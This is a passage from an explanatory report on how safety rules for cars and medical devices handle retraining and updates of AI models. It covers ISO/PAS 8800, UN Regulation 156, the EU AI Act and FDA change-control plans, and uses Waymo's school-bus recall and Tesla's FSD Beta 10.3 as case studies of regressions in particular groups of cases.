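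Under ISO/PAS 8800, a carmaker collects data from its cars on the road, evaluates the risk and chooses countermeasures, which can include retraining the model. If it retrains, it then has to revalidate, reapprove and redeploy the model. A separate clause covers periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, so a carmaker that follows it would review the argument even if the model stayed the same.

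The document sets no general pass mark. ISO explains that AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The document instead offers principles for building an argument for each project. A carmaker therefore has to choose and defend its own slices and margins, without a list to remind it of groups it may have overlooked, such as wheelchair users.

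These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", a form that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO has listed it as due for revision since February 2026, but the 2024 edition is still current. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, handles changes through the safety case and requires the change impact analysis described in the last section.

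#### UN Regulation 156

UN vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them. They work through type approval, in which an authority checks a type of vehicle against technical requirements before the maker can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) extends this system to software updates. Manufacturers need a software update management system, meaning procedures for preparing, recording and delivering updates.

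Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, lists some of what the manufacturer has to record for each update:

- the purpose of the update
- the systems or functions it may affect
- whether it affects any requirement that the vehicle had to meet for type approval

The regulation also uses an identifier called an RXSWIN, where the X stands for the number of another UN regulation. The identifier represents the software that matters for approval under that other regulation, according to the definition quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. An inspector can use it to check whether a car's software matches what the authority approved, but it doesn't show how well the software performs in any slice.

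For the invented pedestrian detector, the manufacturer could fill in the record completely and truthfully without mentioning wheelchair users. The record would list the candidate version's purpose as better detection at night on wet roads and the affected function as pedestrian braking. Whether the update affected type approval would depend on the approval tests. If those used only walking dummies in daylight, the candidate would probably pass them as easily as the deployed version did.

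Details of UN Regulation 156 are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists papers from March and April 2026 about the identifiers in an amended series of the regulation and about its official interpretation. Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, the manufacturer notifies the approval authority of a change to the vehicle type, and the authority either extends the approval or asks for more tests, as is usual in UN vehicle regulations.

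### The EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a company can sell it. The company must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which the 2024 text defines as a change that the company did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

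The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the company determined in advance and described in the technical documentation for the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The documentation must also state the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on.

Car perception models mostly fall outside these duties. EU lawmakers left cars to their existing type-approval rules and told the European Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new type-approval rules. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had taken effect and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some of the covered systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

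### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has the most detailed scheme for approving changes in advance. A manufacturer must normally file a new submission if a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a diagnostic model can easily do that. A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission.

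FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current edition of the guidance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise it as covering what a plan must include, how the FDA reviews it, what users must be told and when a change still needs a new submission. The details below come from the edition before it, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which covers the same subjects. A plan has three parts:

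1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make and the performance it expects from each.
2. **Modification protocol.** It sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass criteria fixed in advance.
3. **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

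The FDA recommends including only a few changes in a plan, each specific enough to test, and the device must keep its intended use. One of its hypothetical examples is software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for primary care staff. The plan allows the manufacturer to add smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum. It doesn't cover heat-sensing cameras or a version that patients use themselves, so either would need a new submission.

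#### Testing against two earlier versions

The manufacturer's tests should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Comparing with the original limits small losses that add up over several releases, and comparing with the last version guards against losing gains made since the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated both problems.

The tests should also confirm that the device still meets specifications that the change was not meant to alter but might affect. A team that fixed wet-road detection under such a plan would therefore also have to check other requirements that the fix might affect.

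Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. If the predicate has a PCCP, the law requires the manufacturer to compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A version modified under a plan can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Small losses in performance that build up under a plan without FDA review therefore can't become the standard for the next device.

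The FDA illustrates the pass criteria with software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the manufacturer's plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a fixed non-inferiority margin of the original device's. If the retrained model meets both criteria, the manufacturer can release it.

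In a second scenario, retraining leaves false alarms and sensitivity unchanged, but the model can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to claim this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions.

#### What happens when a test fails

The plan should state that if a change fails its tests and the failure cannot be resolved, the manufacturer will record it and not make the change. This resembles the release gate described earlier, in which the team keeps the deployed version.

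If the manufacturer finds that the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan, it may test again. This is reasonable when, for example, somebody loaded the wrong images, but it is also a potential loophole, because a second test gives a harmful version another chance to pass by luck. The FDA suggests that manufacturers explain how they will prevent bias if they use the same test data more than once.

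It also suggests that manufacturers describe how they will track harm from each update after release, how they will respond if a new version does worse than earlier ones, and whether they can return devices to a previous version.

#### Results for subgroups

The FDA recommends that training and test data represent the patients who will use the device, including by sex, age, ethnicity and severity of disease. It also suggests that manufacturers consider which high-risk subgroups they need to evaluate, how they will notice changes in performance within subgroups after release, and how they will check that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, does not cause an unacceptable loss in another.

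These are recommendations, and the FDA says that not every question will apply to every device. It does not set a general margin for each subgroup or require a separate non-inferiority test for each, though reviewers can ask for more when they assess a particular plan. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the plan is binding. A manufacturer that departs from it generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can go to court or seize the device.

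The pedestrian detector, though not a medical device, shows why the choice of subgroups in a plan matters. If a plan allowed retraining on wet-road images as long as overall recall did not fall, the candidate version would qualify, and the company could release it without outside review of the result. If the plan also limited the drop in recall for wheelchair users to 3 points, the same candidate would fail.

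The FDA also asks manufacturers to discuss how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is. Losses that are each within the margin can together exceed it.

### How the rules compare

| Rules | What leads to reassessment | Results for subgroups | Changes approved in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Retraining, and periodic review of the safety argument | Left to the company's own argument | No, since ISO does not approve products |
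| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects a type-approval requirement | Not among the records listed above | No |
| EU AI Act (2024 text) | An unplanned change that affects compliance or intended purpose | Accuracy for specific groups in the technical documentation | Yes, for systems that keep learning |
| FDA guidance | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers it | Recommended, with details settled for each device | Yes |

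None of the three legal schemes lists a performance drop in one subgroup as a trigger in its own right. Such a drop may still count, for example by making a medical device less safe, but someone has to measure it first. In practice, that depends on whether the subgroup appears in a plan, an approval test or a company's own requirements.

Advance approval improves safety, because a company that has to wait months for permission to update leaves a known weakness in service and may save up repairs for one large release that is harder to test. But the regulator judges the method before the retrained model exists. If the method tests the wrong slices, the regulator may approve a regression that nobody has looked for. Requiring a plan to list its slices and margins, and to include a random sample of recent cases for people to inspect, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

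### Waymo's school-bus updates

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the investigation came after a Waymo robotaxi in Georgia did not stop properly for a school bus.

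Austin's school district was also collecting cases, recorded by cameras on its buses. In a letter on file with NHTSA, the district wrote that five violations had happened after Waymo assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. In one, a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

According to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), Waymo told the district on 17 November that it had fixed the issue, but on 1 December it received its 20th citation of the school year. The district again asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school, and Waymo refused. On 5 December Waymo announced a voluntary recall, which for software means a formal, recorded correction that may not require a trip to a garage.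 Axios reported that Waymo believed its recent fixes were already sufficient.

Waymo filed the formal recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Its cars passed stopped school buses again on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second time on a route for children with special needs, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. Education Week (2026) reports that the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January, after the district documented 23 incidents. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, cites a local television report of at least six more incidents in Atlanta.

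#### An incomplete fix

The cars' failures around school buses fit the description of an incomplete fix, in which the repaired slice is still not good enough. They would count as a slice regression only if an earlier version had handled school buses properly, and the public record contains no sign that one did. Treating the failures as a regression could send engineers looking for whatever the last update broke when the weakness had been there all along.

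The cars may well have improved. A Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the company had seen "material improvement" since the update, and the counts are compatible with that. The district reported 20 citations by 1 December and 23 incidents by 23 January, an increase of about three in over seven weeks, although that period included the winter holidays. The two totals may also count slightly different things. More importantly, nobody outside the company knows how many stopped buses the cars met in either period, so outsiders can't compare error rates.

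A few weeks without an incident would prove little. By the rule of thumb for tests without failures, a company would need about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses, all handled correctly, to show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo could run that many encounters in simulation or with a bus on a test track, but the results would apply to Austin only if the test buses resembled the ones there.

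The spokesperson also said that Waymo's cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is right, it is an average over all driving and doesn't measure how the cars behave around school buses. School Bus Fleet cites a report that Austin's district recorded thousands of illegal passings that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Without the number of encounters for each group, these counts cannot show whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than people.

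#### Whether perception was the cause

The published accounts do not identify which part of the system failed. The perception model might have failed to recognise the bus, its lights or its stop arm, or it might have recognised all of them and the planning software wrongly decided that the car could proceed. Waymo told The Independent that it and the district had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests a perception problem, because such data would help if the cars handled some buses' lights better than others, but the company might want the same data to test its planner.

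The incidents may have different causes. School Bus Fleet attributed the January passing to human error in its headline. If a person made the mistake, retraining a perception model would not have prevented it, and testing the model alone would not have reproduced it. The NTSB says it is still investigating the January cases and has not yet determined the probable cause, so they cannot count as evidence about the update.

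People noticed the problem because the school district's own cameras recorded the cars, and the district compared the dates with Waymo's assurances. This was in effect an independent test of one slice, using cases the developer had not chosen. Most slices, such as wheelchair users, have no outside observer checking the cars' performance.

### Tesla's FSD Beta 10.3

In October 2021, Tesla released version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system that selected owners were testing on public roads. Drivers soon reported false collision warnings, and the update made some cars brake for no reason. Tesla returned cars to an earlier version, released a corrected one within days and recalled nearly 12,000 cars.

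Tesla's recall report to NHTSA attributed the fault to a break in communication between two chips in the car's computer, which made the neural networks that processed video run less consistently and misjudge the speed of other vehicles. By Tesla's account, retraining did not cause the fault, so tests of the new model on stored images in a data centre might have found nothing wrong. A release test therefore also has to run the complete software on the computer used in the cars, including after restarts and changes of power mode.

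The mistakes were false alarms, which the flip tables for pedestrians leave out. A gate that checks only recall would have passed this version even if the test had reproduced the fault, because needless braking doesn't reduce the number of people a detector finds. Owners noticed within hours because unexpected braking is hard to miss. A detector that silently stopped finding a small group of pedestrians could stay in service far longer.

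### What developers publish about their updates

Neither company published the figures needed to judge its update by slice. Waymo announced an improvement but did not give the number of encounters before and after it. Its description of its approval process, covered in the last section, lists pedestrians and cyclists as a criterion but gives no results for individual versions. Tesla explained the fault but did not publish a comparison of the two versions by type of scene.

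The rules do little to make these regressions public. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to record and store information about each update, but not to publish it. The FDA goes further, recommending that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance a change has to reach, and that labelling give the device's current performance after an update. Companies may leave out trade secrets, and a figure for current performance doesn't show which patients the previous version worked better for.

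A company could publish a table like the one in the worked example, with newly missed and newly found cases for each slice, without releasing its model or images. It would have to name its slices, though, and admit to losses that an average hides. Companies also reasonably worry that a list of weak slices could help someone fool the system. They could share the full table with a regulator and publish only the slices that affect public safety, such as wheelchair users and children near school buses.
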